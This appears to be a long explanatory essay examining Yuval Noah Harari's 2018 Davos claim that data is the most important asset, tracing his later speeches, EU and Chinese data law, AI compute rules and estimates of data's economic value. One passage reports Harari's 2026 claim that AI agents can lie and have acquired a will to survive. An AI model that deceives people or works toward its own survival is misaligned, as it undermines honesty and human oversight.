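# Yuval Noah Harari's 2018 Davos claim that data is replacing land and machines as the most important asset

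## What did Harari say about data at Davos in 2018?

Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, became famous for *Sapiens*, a history of the human species, and *Homo Deus*, about its possible future. On 24 January 2018, he spoke about that future to heads of government, executives and academics at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. He said data had become the most important asset in the world, as land had been in ancient times and machinery in the industrial age, and that whoever controlled it would control the future of life. He also warned of "digital dictatorships", by which he meant regimes that use mass data and artificial intelligence (AI) to monitor, predict and steer their people.

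At his first Davos, Harari spoke on the main Congress Hall stage in a slot between Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron, according to Danaylov (2018), in *Yuval Harari at the World Economic Forum*. The World Economic Forum's recording, *Will the Future Be Human?* (2018), runs 29 minutes and 43 seconds and is posted without a transcript. The other speaker is Gillian Tett of the Financial Times. The best source for long quotations is TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity*, a blog article that follows the talk from start to finish.

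### From engineered bodies to the ownership of data

Harari began by saying that people now alive are "probably one of the last generations of homo sapiens". He had opened a February 2017 lecture, *Homo Deus*, named after his book, in nearly the same words. He predicted that people will learn to engineer bodies, brains and minds, and that this, rather than natural selection, will produce what comes next. He said these would be the main products of the 21st-century economy.

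Harari argued that those who hold data will decide what the new bodies and minds are like. He said that control of land once divided aristocrats from commoners, and control of industrial machinery later divided capitalists from proletarians. Data is now replacing machinery as the most important asset, in his account, and if too much of it ends up in too few hands, humanity will split into different biological species. Landowners and peasants had the same kind of body, but an elite that could redesign organisms might give itself a different one.

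Harari argued that data confers this power because it is now possible to "hack" human beings, meaning to understand people well enough, through data, computing power and biology, to predict and manipulate them. The Soviet secret police could follow a man all day and still not know what he felt, because they had neither the computers nor the biological knowledge to interpret what was going on inside him. Harari linked biology to computing with the slogan "organisms are algorithms". He had explained it in the 2017 lecture with the example of a baboon that sees bananas near a lion. The baboon has to weigh the chance of starving against the chance of being caught, and its nervous system makes this calculation in a split second, producing a feeling of courage or fear. If feelings are calculations of this kind, an outside system with enough measurements could do them too. At Davos, Harari used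 himself as an example. He had spent years denying to himself that he was gay, and he thought that an algorithm run by Amazon, Alibaba or the secret police would detect this sooner than he had, by tracking a teenager's eye movements, blood pressure and brain activity.

Harari then turned to politics. Democracies distribute information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them in one place. Distribution worked better in the 20th century, which in Harari's view is one of the main reasons democracy won. AI and machine learning might reverse that advantage by making it efficient to process all information centrally. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser reviewed the talk in WAMC's *Biometric Data And The Rise Of Digital Dictatorship* (2018) and retold Harari's illustration, in which the North Korean government makes citizens wear a bracelet that sends biometric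 readings to state data centres and so learns how they feel about their leader.

Harari considered one possibility even more radical than dictatorship: an elite with the data might redesign life itself, since what one can hack one can usually also engineer. He therefore closed by demanding that governments regulate the ownership of data. He said that laws for land and machines are old and familiar, but data "is everywhere and nowhere at the same time", and anyone can copy it. He also rejected transferring data from corporations to governments, because he did not think governments were ready "to be entrusted with the future of life and the universe". He proposed no alternative, saying that the discussion had hardly begun and nobody should expect instant answers. TechTalks regretted that he had not discussed giving people ownership of their own data.

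Very little of this argument concerns what data earns. Harari ranks data first because its holders could use it to predict people, rule them and eventually redesign them. He expected engineered bodies to be the century's main product, but they were not on sale in 2018. Cooper's *Yuval Noah Harari on the power of data, artificial intelligence*, broadcast on CBS in 2021, includes a clip of the talk in which Harari places the engineering "in the coming generations". His claim about the most important asset today therefore relied heavily on a product that did not yet exist. TechTalks offers some economic evidence, that six of the ten most powerful companies were technology firms with very large stores of data. This appears to be the blogger's own addition, since it is not in the quotations from Harari.

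### The wording and the hedges

Agence France-Presse (AFP) quoted the talk a little differently. In *Data doom*, AFP's report by Lloyd Parry (2018), the future "will be decided by the people who own the data", while in TechTalks it belongs to "those who control the data". The difference matters legally, because owning something means having a right that courts will enforce, while controlling it means being able to use it and keep others out, with or without such a right. A phone company, for example, can control a record of its customers' movements without owning it.

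The two quotations probably come from the same passage. AFP's sentence reads like the answer to a question about what our successors will look like, and TechTalks' reads like the sentence that came straight after it. Harari also moved from owning data to controlling it when his publisher asked him for the most important question facing humankind, in Penguin's *Are politicians doing enough to prepare the world for the 21st Century?* He replied "Who owns the data" and explained that those who control the data control the future of life. The remaining differences are small. AFP has "digital dictatorship" in the singular, "different species" where TechTalks has "species", and elites who might "engineer" the future of life where TechTalks has them re-engineer it. Only the recording can settle the exact wording.

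Harari qualified his conclusions, and both reports preserve the qualifications. He said digital dictatorships will arise "if we are not careful", and people will live under them "if democracy cannot adapt". AI "might" swing the pendulum towards centralised data processing. Humanity will split into species if too much data becomes concentrated, and elites "might" gain the power to redesign life. He stated his premises without qualification: data is the most important asset, organisms are algorithms, and we have reached the point where we can hack human beings. But he wavered on the last of these, because a few minutes later he spoke of what would happen "once we have algorithms" that understand people better than they understand themselves.

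He was vague about dates as well. getAbstract's *Will the Future Be Human?*, a summary of the recording, gives one or two centuries until beings unlike us are in charge. Gleiser reported that Harari, asked when all this would happen, said decades or possibly a century. The two estimates may refer to different stages, the hacking first and the new species later, but neither account makes this clear. Gleiser thought the vagueness was appropriate, but it bothered him that Harari seemed to treat the outcome as more or less settled when science can only incompletely map a brain of some 85 billion neurons. That criticism is fair to Harari's premises but less fair to his conclusions, nearly all of which are conditional.

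### "Is" or "will be"?

Harari described the shift from land to machines to data several times in 2018, sometimes saying that data was already the most important asset and sometimes that it was still becoming so. At Davos he said that data "is the most important asset in the world" and, a moment later, that it "is replacing machinery". In his TED talk *Why fascism is so tempting*, he said that it "is replacing both land and machines". In *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, a Nautilus interview about his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, he said, "Now data is the most important resource." But in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), an essay for The Atlantic that October, he wrote that data "will eclipse both land and machinery". In the Penguin interview, he gave both versions in a single answer.

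The claim that data is the most important asset can be tested against evidence from January 2018. One can check what companies paid for data, how much of their income depended on it, and whether states bargained and fought over it harder than over farmland, oilfields or chip factories. A clear result in favour of land or machinery would count against Harari. The claim that data *will* eclipse them during the 21st century is very hard to refute, because it has until 2100 to come true and includes no measure of importance. No figure from 2018 or this year can disprove it, so one can only ask whether the mechanism is sound and whether things are moving in the predicted direction.

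"Important" is also ambiguous, because Harari uses "asset" for whatever gives its owners economic and political power, and one can exist without the other. For example, a police state might get a great deal of political power from files that no company would buy, and an advertising firm might grow rich on data that never changed a vote. Someone could therefore consistently accept the Davos claim about one kind of power and reject it about the other.

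The Atlantic essay, which Harari adapted from *21 Lessons*, is the fullest written version of the argument. He argued that Google, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent only appear to be in the advertising business. They give away services to capture attention, and the data they collect is "worth more than any advertising revenue", though he gave no figure for this. He also argued that the wish to gather all information in one place, which had crippled the Soviet Union, could become a strength because machine learning improves with more information. A government that ignored privacy and put everything about a billion people into one database would end up with better algorithms than a society that held partial records on a million. A regime that made its citizens hand over their DNA and medical records would gain an immense advantage in genetics.

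He was also milder about nationalisation in print, writing that it "could offer one solution" and would certainly curb the corporations, but that history suggested people are not necessarily better off under overmighty governments. He advised preventing too much data from being concentrated in too few hands and finding ways to keep distributed processing more efficient than centralised processing. Neither requires settling who owns the data, which is odd in an essay that calls ownership the "big question".

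Harari argued in the essay that AI was dangerous because it would do exactly what powerful people told it to do. People should fear it, he wrote, because "it will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel."

### From a tool to an agent

Two years later Harari was back at Davos with a formula. Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, called it perhaps the defining equation of life in the twenty-first century:

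B × C × D = AHH

In Harari's formula, biological knowledge (B) times computing power (C) times data (D) equals the ability to hack humans. The ingredients are those of 2018, but because they are multiplied, data contributes nothing if either of the other two is zero. Taken literally, an extra unit of data adds B × C, which is nothing for a government with no computers and no biologists and a great deal for one with plenty of both. The formula doesn't rank data above the other two factors, and where data is plentiful and computing power is scarce, computing power is the constraint. Harari attached no units, and it would be silly to treat a line written for a conference hall as a model. Still, it is more careful than his statement about the most important asset, and harder to turn into a slogan about data alone.

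In his 2020 speech, Harari also extended the argument from classes to countries. He asked whether a country would still be independent or would have become a "data-colony" if, in twenty years, somebody in San Francisco or Beijing knew the whole medical and personal history of all its politicians, judges and journalists. He was a little more cautious about hacking than at Davos in 2018. He had said then that corporations and governments could already do it systematically, but in 2020 he said they would "soon" be able to. He told the audience that these were possibilities, not prophecies. He also said he was not talking about robots rebelling, only about "far more primitive AI" in the hands of people.

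By 2021 Harari sounded less sure that people would keep control. He told Cooper that AI systems "are already gaining power over us", and the programme gave lenders' algorithms and automated trading as examples. He still treated data as central, calling it "worth much more than money". As proof, he said that big corporations had paid billions for WhatsApp and Instagram, which made no money, because the apps produced data. This is one of the few places where he uses an economic fact to defend his claim about the present, but the defence is weak. A company that buys Instagram also gets its users and brand and removes a competitor, so the price does not show what the data alone was worth.

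By then he also had three proposals. Anyone who takes a person's data should use it to help that person, not to manipulate them. Any increase in surveillance of individuals should come with an increase in surveillance of corporations and governments. And nobody should ever let all the data collect in one place. These proposals limit how data is used and concentrated, and a legislature could adopt them without creating a property right in data, although he had asked lawmakers in 2018 to regulate ownership.

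The larger change came with *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks. Edwards (2024), who interviewed him for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, summed up its theme as human communication networks and how AI "could ultimately beat us at our own game". Harari was blunter at a Tokyo event for the book, reported in Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025). He said AI is "an agent, not a tool", the first technology that can make decisions without human help, including decisions about what to bomb. When he wrote *Homo Deus*, he had thought such things might be hundreds of years away and mostly a matter for philosophers, but now people at AI companies in the United States and China were telling him that they could have artificial general intelligence within five years, or even one.

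Harari gave the Davos audience the same message in January 2026, in a talk transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He said that a knife is a tool because the person holding it decides whether to cut salad or commit murder, while AI is a knife that can make that decision by itself. He said AI can invent things and lie, and claimed that in the previous four years AI agents had shown that they can acquire a will to survive. He compared them to immigrants who arrive at the speed of light without visas, and asked each leader present whether their country would recognise AI agents as legal persons, able to own property and go to court. He did not mention data in the prepared talk.

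Harari now treats AI itself as an agent, which contradicts what he wrote in 2018. In the Atlantic essay and the Nautilus interview, he already expected people to hand more and more decisions to algorithms because the algorithms would choose better. But in that account people gave the authority away, and the algorithms had no purposes of their own. His Davos claim that "those who control the data control the future" depends on the systems that use the data doing what their owners want. An AI with its own purposes might not, so a company could hold all the data in the world and still lose control of what happens next.

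Harari still has some of his older worry about data colonies. In 2026 he said the AI immigrants would probably be loyal to a corporation or a government across the ocean, most likely in China or the United States. He did not explain how that loyalty fits with a will to survive. But his question about legal persons goes further than anything in the 2018 talk. Land, machines and data are all things that somebody owns, while an AI with the right to hold property could itself be an owner.

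## Who else said it, how did it spread, and what did lawmakers do?

By January 2018, people in business and politics had been saying for years that data was the most valuable thing a company or country could control. The British mathematician Clive Humby gave the idea its best-known form in 2006, when he titled a speech to the Association of National Advertisers "Data is the new oil", according to *Data as a commodity*, a page from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. Michael Palmer wrote in a blog post that November that data is like crude oil, valuable but not really usable until someone refines it, a condition the slogan leaves out.

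The Economist's *The world's most valuable resource is no longer oil, but data* (2017) came closer to Harari's wording. It pointed out that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft were the five most valuable listed companies in the world, and that together they had made over $25 billion in net profit in the first quarter of 2017. This shows that companies with a lot of data were making a lot of money, but not that the data was the source of it, since Apple mostly sold phones. The article called for a new approach to antitrust rules and did not propose a new kind of property.

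Harari had made an earlier version of the claim in *Homo Deus*, where he described "dataism", a term the columnist David Brooks had used in 2013, as a new ideology that values everything by its contribution to the flow of data. Talks.cam lists his September 2016 Cambridge lecture on the subject as *The Rise of Data Religion*. In Noema's *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'*, an interview from when the book was new, he explained dataism through the history of authority. People once looked for authority in heaven, then in their own feelings as voters and customers, and were now starting to look for it in "the Google cloud and the Microsoft cloud". The interview already included his example of the North Korean bracelet, which would register a jump in the wearer's blood pressure at the sight of a picture of Kim Jong Un.

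The Davos talk has the same three-step structure, but the steps are now land, machines and data. Harari had moved from a claim about whom people obey to one about what they own, which needs more evidence. In the interview he said there was a good chance that the wisdom of algorithms would be "just a myth" that people believed anyway. A myth can be enough to give someone authority, but at Davos he said that algorithms could hack human beings, which is possible only if the algorithms actually work.

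### The other speeches at Davos

Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India, called data "the greatest asset" at the same meeting on 23 January, the day before Harari's talk. He said there was a race to control it because people already believed that "the controller of data will dominate the future".

The World Economic Forum (2018) scheduled the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, for 14:20 on 24 January, and its page for Harari's session gives 15:15. Merkel called data the raw material of the 21st century. According to Chu (2018), in *Angela Merkel at Davos*, she said that the question "who owns that data?" would decide whether democracy and prosperity could be combined. But she also thought Europe was spending too long on it. In Germany.info's *Davos* (2018), a German government summary, she contrasted China, where the state works closely with the institutions that gather data, with Europe,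 which debated the matter philosophically and got few practical results. Lloyd Parry quoted her fear that Europe would be too slow "while we are still asking who really owns our data". In his session, Harari asked for more discussion of who owns data.

The investor George Soros gave a dinner speech during the same summit. Fortune (2018) quoted him as saying "There could be an alliance" between authoritarian states and data-rich technology monopolies, which would combine corporate and state surveillance. He wanted governments to regulate the companies as public utilities. He returned a year later, and in *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum* (Soros, 2019) he quoted himself as having said that the alliance "is emerging". Harari similarly shifted between describing the present and predicting the future.

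A week after the meeting, GZERO Media's *Is Data The Key To The 21st Century?* listed Merkel, Modi, Soros and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, but not Harari, as having "more or less agreed" that whoever controlled data would win the century's contest for power.

Harari added the history of land, machines and data, and the prediction that humanity might split into species. In his history, the holders of data become a ruling class like the landowners and factory owners before them, which is a stronger claim than saying some companies are too profitable. The damage he predicted would also be permanent, since no reform could reverse a split into species, whereas land reform can break up large estates. If he is right about the split, lawmakers have to act before the data becomes concentrated, so his demand was more urgent than The Economist's or Soros's.

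### Press, book and technology executives

The AFP report of 26 January included Harari's claim that the owners of data would control the future of life, but left out the history of land and machines meant to explain why. In it, Lloyd Parry arranged the week's warnings as five stages on the way to a digital dystopia, starting with robots taking jobs and ending with dehumanisation. He quoted Harari on hacking humans, digital dictatorship and humanity's split into species.

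Marcelo Gleiser restored the historical comparison in his column of 28 February, first posted on the blog 13.7 Cosmos & Culture. He called the control of data a third grand revolution, after the agrarian and industrial ones, and agreed that trouble had started whenever too few people owned the land or the machinery. Besides his scientific objection to Harari, he argued that customers can punish companies, as several American firms had just found when public pressure led them to cut their ties with the National Rifle Association. Such pressure works against a shop or an airline, but it is much less effective against a secret police force or a company whose customers cannot see what it does with their data.

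Harari repeated the land, machines and data sequence in September while promoting *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. In an interview with the Boston radio station WBUR, which ITEGA partly transcribed, he explained the problem of owning data better than he had at Davos. He said the owner of a field can build a fence, stand at the gate and decide who goes in, but nobody can do that with data. He ranked "who owns the data?" among the top three political issues of the day and complained that people preferred to argue about immigration because they felt they understood it.

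Technology executives liked Harari, which worried him. The New York Times (2018) followed him around Silicon Valley that autumn. Reed Hastings of Netflix gave him a dinner party, Alphabet's research division X invited him in, and Bill Gates reviewed the book warmly. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, found this strange, because Harari's argument undermined the advertising model that funded many of these companies. Harari suspected that his message did not threaten the executives. He said that anyone elites coddle so much must not want to frighten them, and could become "the intellectual entertainment".

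A simpler explanation, at least for the claim about data, is that it flattered the people who ran data companies. Harari told them they might soon control the future of life, which was an accusation but also about the grandest description of their business that anyone has offered. The article shows how popular Harari was with executives but has little on whether they accepted his views on data. Hastings and the Twitter chief Jack Dorsey praised his clarity, his meditation and his life without a phone.

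### How warnings became "plans"

During the pandemic, some people circulated Harari's warnings as confessions. Logically Facts' *False* (2022) examined a video by JP Sears, a YouTube comedian and conspiracy theorist, which used clips mainly from the 2018 Davos talk. Sears presented Harari as laying out a plan to dominate people through "organism hacking". When Harari said that we can hack humans, by "we" he meant humanity, but Sears made it sound as if he meant the World Economic Forum. Sears also took the line about digital dictatorships out of context, so that Harari seemed to favour them.

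Lead Stories (2022) documented the same trick in an Instagram compilation. In one clip, from an April 2020 interview, Harari said that governments now wanted to know what was happening under people's skin. In the full interview, he was answering a question about which emergency measures might become permanent, and he called surveillance the most dangerous. The compilation stopped before he added that it could lead to "new unprecedented totalitarian regimes" if it outlasted the epidemic.

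Other posts wrongly described Harari as an adviser to the World Economic Forum. Malashenko (2023), in *Video Does NOT Show 'Lead Advisor To The World Economic Forum'*, checked a clip that supposedly showed the Forum's lead adviser planning to hook "useless people" on drugs and video games. Harari did not hold that post, and the clip came from a discussion recorded before the pandemic about the dangers of technology and unequal health care. The Journal found a similar image with a quotation about not needing most of the population. AAP FactCheck's *Bonkers Bible claim twists author's words* reported that a Forum spokesman had already told USA Today that Harari was neither an adviser nor an employee. These checks establish what Harari said and what the editors removed in particular clips and posts, but they do not measure how many people believed the edited versions.

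### The European Union tries ownership and drops it

Harari asked governments to regulate the ownership of data, which the European Union had considered doing a year earlier. In January 2017 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, floated a "data producer's right" in a communication on the data economy, accompanied by a staff paper, *free flow of data and emerging issues of the European data economy* (2017). In *The "Data Producer's Right"* (Wolters Kluwer), the legal scholar Bernt Hugenholtz described it as a property right in machine-generated data that was non-personal or anonymised. The holder would have had exclusive use of the data and could have licensed it or transferred the right. Hugenholtz wrote that the Commission was apparently responding to the German car industry.

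Harari was worried about data on heartbeats, DNA and sexual orientation, whereas the right would have covered data such as engine temperatures. If carmakers had obtained the right, as seems likely, it would also have strengthened the companies that already held the data.

The economist Wolfgang Kerber (2017) examined the proposal and concluded that he could not recommend it, although rights of access might help in certain sectors. One reason to doubt the proposal is that an exclusive right adds little new data. A car produces data as a by-product of driving, and the maker would sell the car anyway. Property in land, by contrast, gets more food grown, because a farmer who does not own the harvest has little reason to plant. An exclusive right also lets the holder keep repair shops and insurers away from existing data. Open Future's *The argument against property rights in data* similarly argued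 that a new property right would add another obstacle to access. BEUC (2018), a study for the European consumer organisation, opposed any ownership regime for data.

The law firm Bird & Bird took the other side in *Data Ownership*, arguing that companies had no certainty about who owned the data they gathered and processed, and that this could not last in an economy built on data. It proposed a flexible, non-exclusive ownership right, with a duty to keep the data traceable. This avoids the worst of the lock-in, but an owner who cannot exclude others has something much more like a right of access than like ownership of land.

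On 25 April 2018, three months after Harari's talk, the European Commission reported that stakeholders did not favour a data ownership right. Many stakeholders had replied that the crucial question between businesses was "how access is organised". The Commission settled for principles that companies should follow in their contracts, such as being open about who gets the data and recognising that several parties help to create it.

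### What Europe enacted

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over data about them without making them its owners. They can see and correct the data, object to some uses, and in some cases have a company delete it or move it elsewhere. Data about health, genetics, biometrics and sexual orientation gets extra protection. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers facts that indirectly reveal a person's orientation, such as a spouse's name. Harari's example of an algorithm that works out that a teenager is gay is similar, though a secret police force would likely ignore the ruling.

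The GDPR does not give people a share of the income from their data, as the BEUC study pointed out. Supporters of payment have a fair objection, since users help to create something valuable and get only a free service in return. But payment would not solve Harari's problem, because a company that bought the medical records of every person on Earth would still have them all. People short of money would probably sell first, and anyone who sold their DNA would also be selling information about relatives who had not agreed to the sale.

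The European Union's Data Act covers data from connected products such as cars, tractors and medical devices. It entered into force on 11 January 2024, and most of it has applied since 12 September 2025, according to FEBIS's *Data Act*. The preamble to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), explains why lawmakers avoided ownership. At least two parties, the product's maker and its user, generate the data, so general rights of access and use are "preferable to awarding exclusive rights". The preamble also says that the Act gives companies holding the data no new right to use it.

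Under the Act, a farmer who owns, rents or leases a tractor full of sensors counts as its user. He can get the readings and have the manufacturer send them to an independent mechanic. His right to the data comes from his right to the machine, which is awkward for the idea that data has replaced machines.

The Act also leaves out information that a company infers or derives from the readings with complex proprietary algorithms. The farmer gets the engine temperatures, but not necessarily the manufacturer's prediction of when the engine will fail. This is a large gap for anyone who shares Harari's worry, because the hackers he warns about get their power from inferences. The GDPR still applies to personal data and covers some of the gap. The Act bars the very large platforms that EU law calls "gatekeepers" from receiving data under these sharing rights, a limit on concentration that Harari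 might like.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Data Act in its Digital Omnibus package. The changes would bring several other EU data laws into the Act and let governments demand companies' data only in public emergencies. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025), a marked-up copy of the law, still begins with making data available to users and other recipients. The proposal would revise the system of access to data without replacing it with ownership.

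The dates suggest that Harari had little influence on the main European choices. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, the Commission raised the idea of a producer's right in January 2017, and critics of that right had made their case before he spoke at Davos. A biography of Harari from YES, a conference on Ukraine and Europe, lists meetings with Macron, Merkel and the presidents of Argentina and Germany. But a meeting is weak evidence of influence on a law, and the Commission said it dropped the idea of data ownership because of its consultation.

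### China puts data beside land

China's leaders came closest to Harari's wording. In an April 2020 policy document, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council (China's cabinet) listed data alongside land, labour, capital and technology as a factor of production, an input that an economy uses to make things. They wanted markets to allocate all five better.

China's list is only loosely similar to Harari's claim, because it adds data to land and capital, while he describes data replacing land and machines as the most important asset. A planner who accepts the list still has to find land for factories and capital for machinery. "Factor of production" is also a standard economics term, so nobody needed Harari to arrive at it.

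In December 2022 the Chinese leadership followed up with guidelines on data property. The guidelines set out a right to hold data, a right to process and use it, and a right to run a business selling data products. Different parties can have different rights in the same data, and the guidelines do not first settle who owns it. This approach is friendlier to data markets than the European one, but both China and the EU avoided naming a single owner, which Harari's question seems to call for.

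### Rules for chips and models

While lawmakers were working on access to data, they also began to regulate the computing power that turns data into AI, and the resulting models. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has revised the rules several times since. The US government could not stop Chinese companies from collecting data on their own citizens, and it would struggle to stop anyone copying a file. Chips can be smuggled, but they are easier to control because they are physical objects from a small number of factories, and officials can require a licence to export them.

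The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses compute to decide which general-purpose models need the strictest rules. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A common approximation shows where data comes in:

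C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. So more training data can make a model subject to the stricter rules, but so can more parameters, and even a vast archive doesn't count toward the threshold if nobody trains on it.

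The threshold is only a rough proxy for danger, because a developer with better methods can build a more capable model with less compute. The Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold, using criteria that include the quality or size of the training data.

An American executive order of October 2023 tied its rules more directly to the kind of data used. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the limit was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Harari had also thought data was most dangerous in biology. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

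## Has data overtaken land and machines as the most important asset?

An asset can be the most important because it is worth the most money, because it is the input that producers find hardest to get more of, or because it gives its owners the most political power. An asset that ranks first in one of these senses often doesn't in the others. Drinking water, for example, is more useful than diamonds but much cheaper, because there is more of it. We can learn a good deal about value and scarcity from prices and company spending, but to judge political power we need evidence of what governments manage to do with the data they hold.

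### What land and data are worth

By market value, land and buildings are far ahead. The consulting firm McKinsey publishes a yearly balance sheet of the world's assets, and its 2026 edition puts total wealth at $600 trillion in 2025. Households own $570 trillion of that, about half in real estate, and they hold two-thirds of the world's real estate. That implies all real estate is worth roughly $430 trillion, or about 70% of the world's wealth. The first edition, in 2021, covered ten countries and found two-thirds of net worth in real estate and land, according to the NZ Herald.

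Data is much harder to value, because companies seldom sell it and rarely list it on their balance sheets. The System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for measuring economies, first recognised data as an asset in its own right in its 2025 revision, which countries are due to adopt in 2029–2030. The Eurostat-IMF task team's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts* explains that data is information that someone produces by observing things and recording them digitally, and that brings an economic benefit in production. The definition excludes paper files and treats analysing data as making a different product.

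Since there is seldom a price, statisticians add up what the data cost to make:

Investment in data = markup × sum over occupations of (workers × wage × share of time spent producing data)

Suppose a firm employs ten database administrators at $100,000 each. *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026), a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, counts 60% of such workers' time, which gives $600,000. A markup of two, to cover electricity, equipment, other inputs and a return on capital, would raise this to $1.2 million. Statisticians then add up these sums year by year and reduce their value as the data goes stale. The handbook's default useful life is five years.

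Canada was one of the first countries to try this. Statistics Canada's *The value of data in Canada* (2019) put the country's data at C$105–151 billion at the end of 2018. Canadian land alone, without buildings, was worth about C$4.2 trillion in early 2017, according to Global News' *76% of Canada's national wealth is wrapped up in real estate* (2018). The dates do not quite match, but the ratio is clear enough:

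105 ÷ 4,200 = 2.5%, and 151 ÷ 4,200 = 3.6%

So Canada's data was worth about 3% as much as its land. Data, databases and data science together were worth C$157–217 billion, or 6–8% of the C$2,589 billion that Canada had in non-residential buildings, machinery and intellectual property.

Four years later, three of the agency's statisticians, Amegble, Bugge and Sinclair (2023), revised the method in *Estimation of Investment in and Stock of Data and Databases*. Their estimate of the stock of data and databases for the same year was 70–75% smaller, which would bring the ratio to land down to around 1%. They counted less of people's working time, removed data that firms use for less than a year, and assumed that the rest lasts about six years instead of the earlier paper's 25. They called such estimates "extremely sensitive" to methods and assumptions. Such a large change makes these figures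 a poor guide to what data is worth, though both are far below the value of land.

Santiago Calderón valued data and databases in the United States at $1.966 trillion in 2024. The Federal Reserve put the market value of real estate owned by households and nonprofits at $51 trillion that year, so data and databases were worth just under 4% as much.

The American figures also cover enough years to show a trend, which bears on Harari's milder claim that data "will eclipse" land and machinery. Data and databases made up around 4% of private non-residential fixed assets from 2002 to 2018, and 4.23% in 2024. Their share of private intellectual property fell over the whole period, from 26.4% to 22.6%. If data is replacing machinery, the change is barely visible in these accounts. Land, meanwhile, has continued to rise in value. CEIC's *Canada Balance Sheet* puts Canadian land at C$6.5 trillion in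 September 2024, and the increase since early 2017 is more than ten times Statistics Canada's highest estimate of the whole data-related stock.

### Why cost may understate the value of data

The best objection to all these ratios is that they compare the market price of land with the production cost of data. Valuing data by its cost gives some strange results. In Statistics Canada's 2019 estimate, customer-service representatives produced about two-fifths of the investment in data for 2018. Data that a sensor records automatically adds almost nothing to the total, because collecting it takes almost no labour. In the revised estimates for 2021, construction accounts for 22.9% of Canadian investment in data and databases, and information and cultural industries for 2.8%. It is hard to believe that builders matter eight times as much to the data economy as broadcasters, publishers and phone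 companies.

Statistics Canada accepted that its figures were a lower bound and gave the example of an invented company whose books value years of purchase records at $5 million. An app developer then finds a new use for the records and pays $200 million, although nobody has collected any new data. If all Canadian data were undervalued by the same factor of 40, it would be worth C$4.2–6.0 trillion, as much as the land or more. The error would have to be roughly that large for Harari to be right about value, but there is no evidence of anything close to it across a whole economy, and most datasets will never find such a buyer.

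Another way to look for the missing value is to compare companies' stock market value with their recorded assets. McKinsey puts American equity at 3.7 times GDP and 2.4 times companies' net assets. Investors therefore value American companies at about 2.2 times GDP more than their recorded assets, while the property of households and nonprofits is worth about 1.7 times GDP. For data to have overtaken housing by this measure, it would have to account for more than three-quarters of that gap. That is a stretch, because the gap also includes brands, market power and hopes for future profits from AI. McKinsey itself points to the rise in profits, whose share of GDP has doubled from its average before 2000. A crash could also wipe out much of the gap in a month, even though companies would still have the same data.

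### Many people can use the same data

Data is cheap partly because it is non-rival, meaning that many people can use it at once without using it up. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2020) built a model around this property in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. At its core is an equation for a firm's output:

Y = D^η × L

Here Y is output, L is labour, D is the data the firm can use, and η (eta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much data helps. With η at 0.06, the value in the paper's numerical example, doubling a firm's workforce doubles its output, but doubling its data raises output by only about 4%, because 2^0.06 is about 1.04.

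If two rivals of the same size give each other copies of their data, and the datasets do not overlap, each firm has twice as much data and produces 4% more, although neither has gathered anything new. Two farmers cannot double their land this way. Jones and Tonetti also found that firms may refuse to share, because a competitor could use the data to displace them, and that the economy then loses most of the benefit of non-rivalry.

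Something that anyone can copy may be very useful and still sell for a low price, so the small numbers in the national accounts do not prove that data is unimportant. But Harari's comparison with the landowning aristocracy works only if the owners of data can keep others from having it. A lord who took a field deprived the peasants of it, but a hospital still has its records after a company copies them. To become a ruling class in Harari's sense, the holders of data would have to stop everyone else from getting a copy.

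### Each doubling of data buys less

The returns to data also diminish, and AI researchers have measured how fast. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text. N is again the number of parameters and D the number of tokens it learns from. E is the error that no model can remove, because people's writing is never fully predictable. The team's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For their own model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives:

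1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Doubling the data multiplies the last term by 2^−0.28, or 0.82, so it falls from 0.163 to 0.134. The total falls by 1.5%, to about 1.91.

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, found in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024) that the published numbers did not fit the original results well. Their corrected values were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these, doubling the data reduces the loss by only about 0.9%. But with either set of values, doubling the data eliminates 11–12% of the loss that can be eliminated. Small reductions in loss can also noticeably improve what a model can do. However, training on twice the data takes twice the computing power, so extra data is of little use to someone who cannot get more chips.

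The formula is now outdated. Developers often train models on far more text than it recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards, and they put much more effort into training after the first pass through the text. The formula also treats all tokens as equally good.

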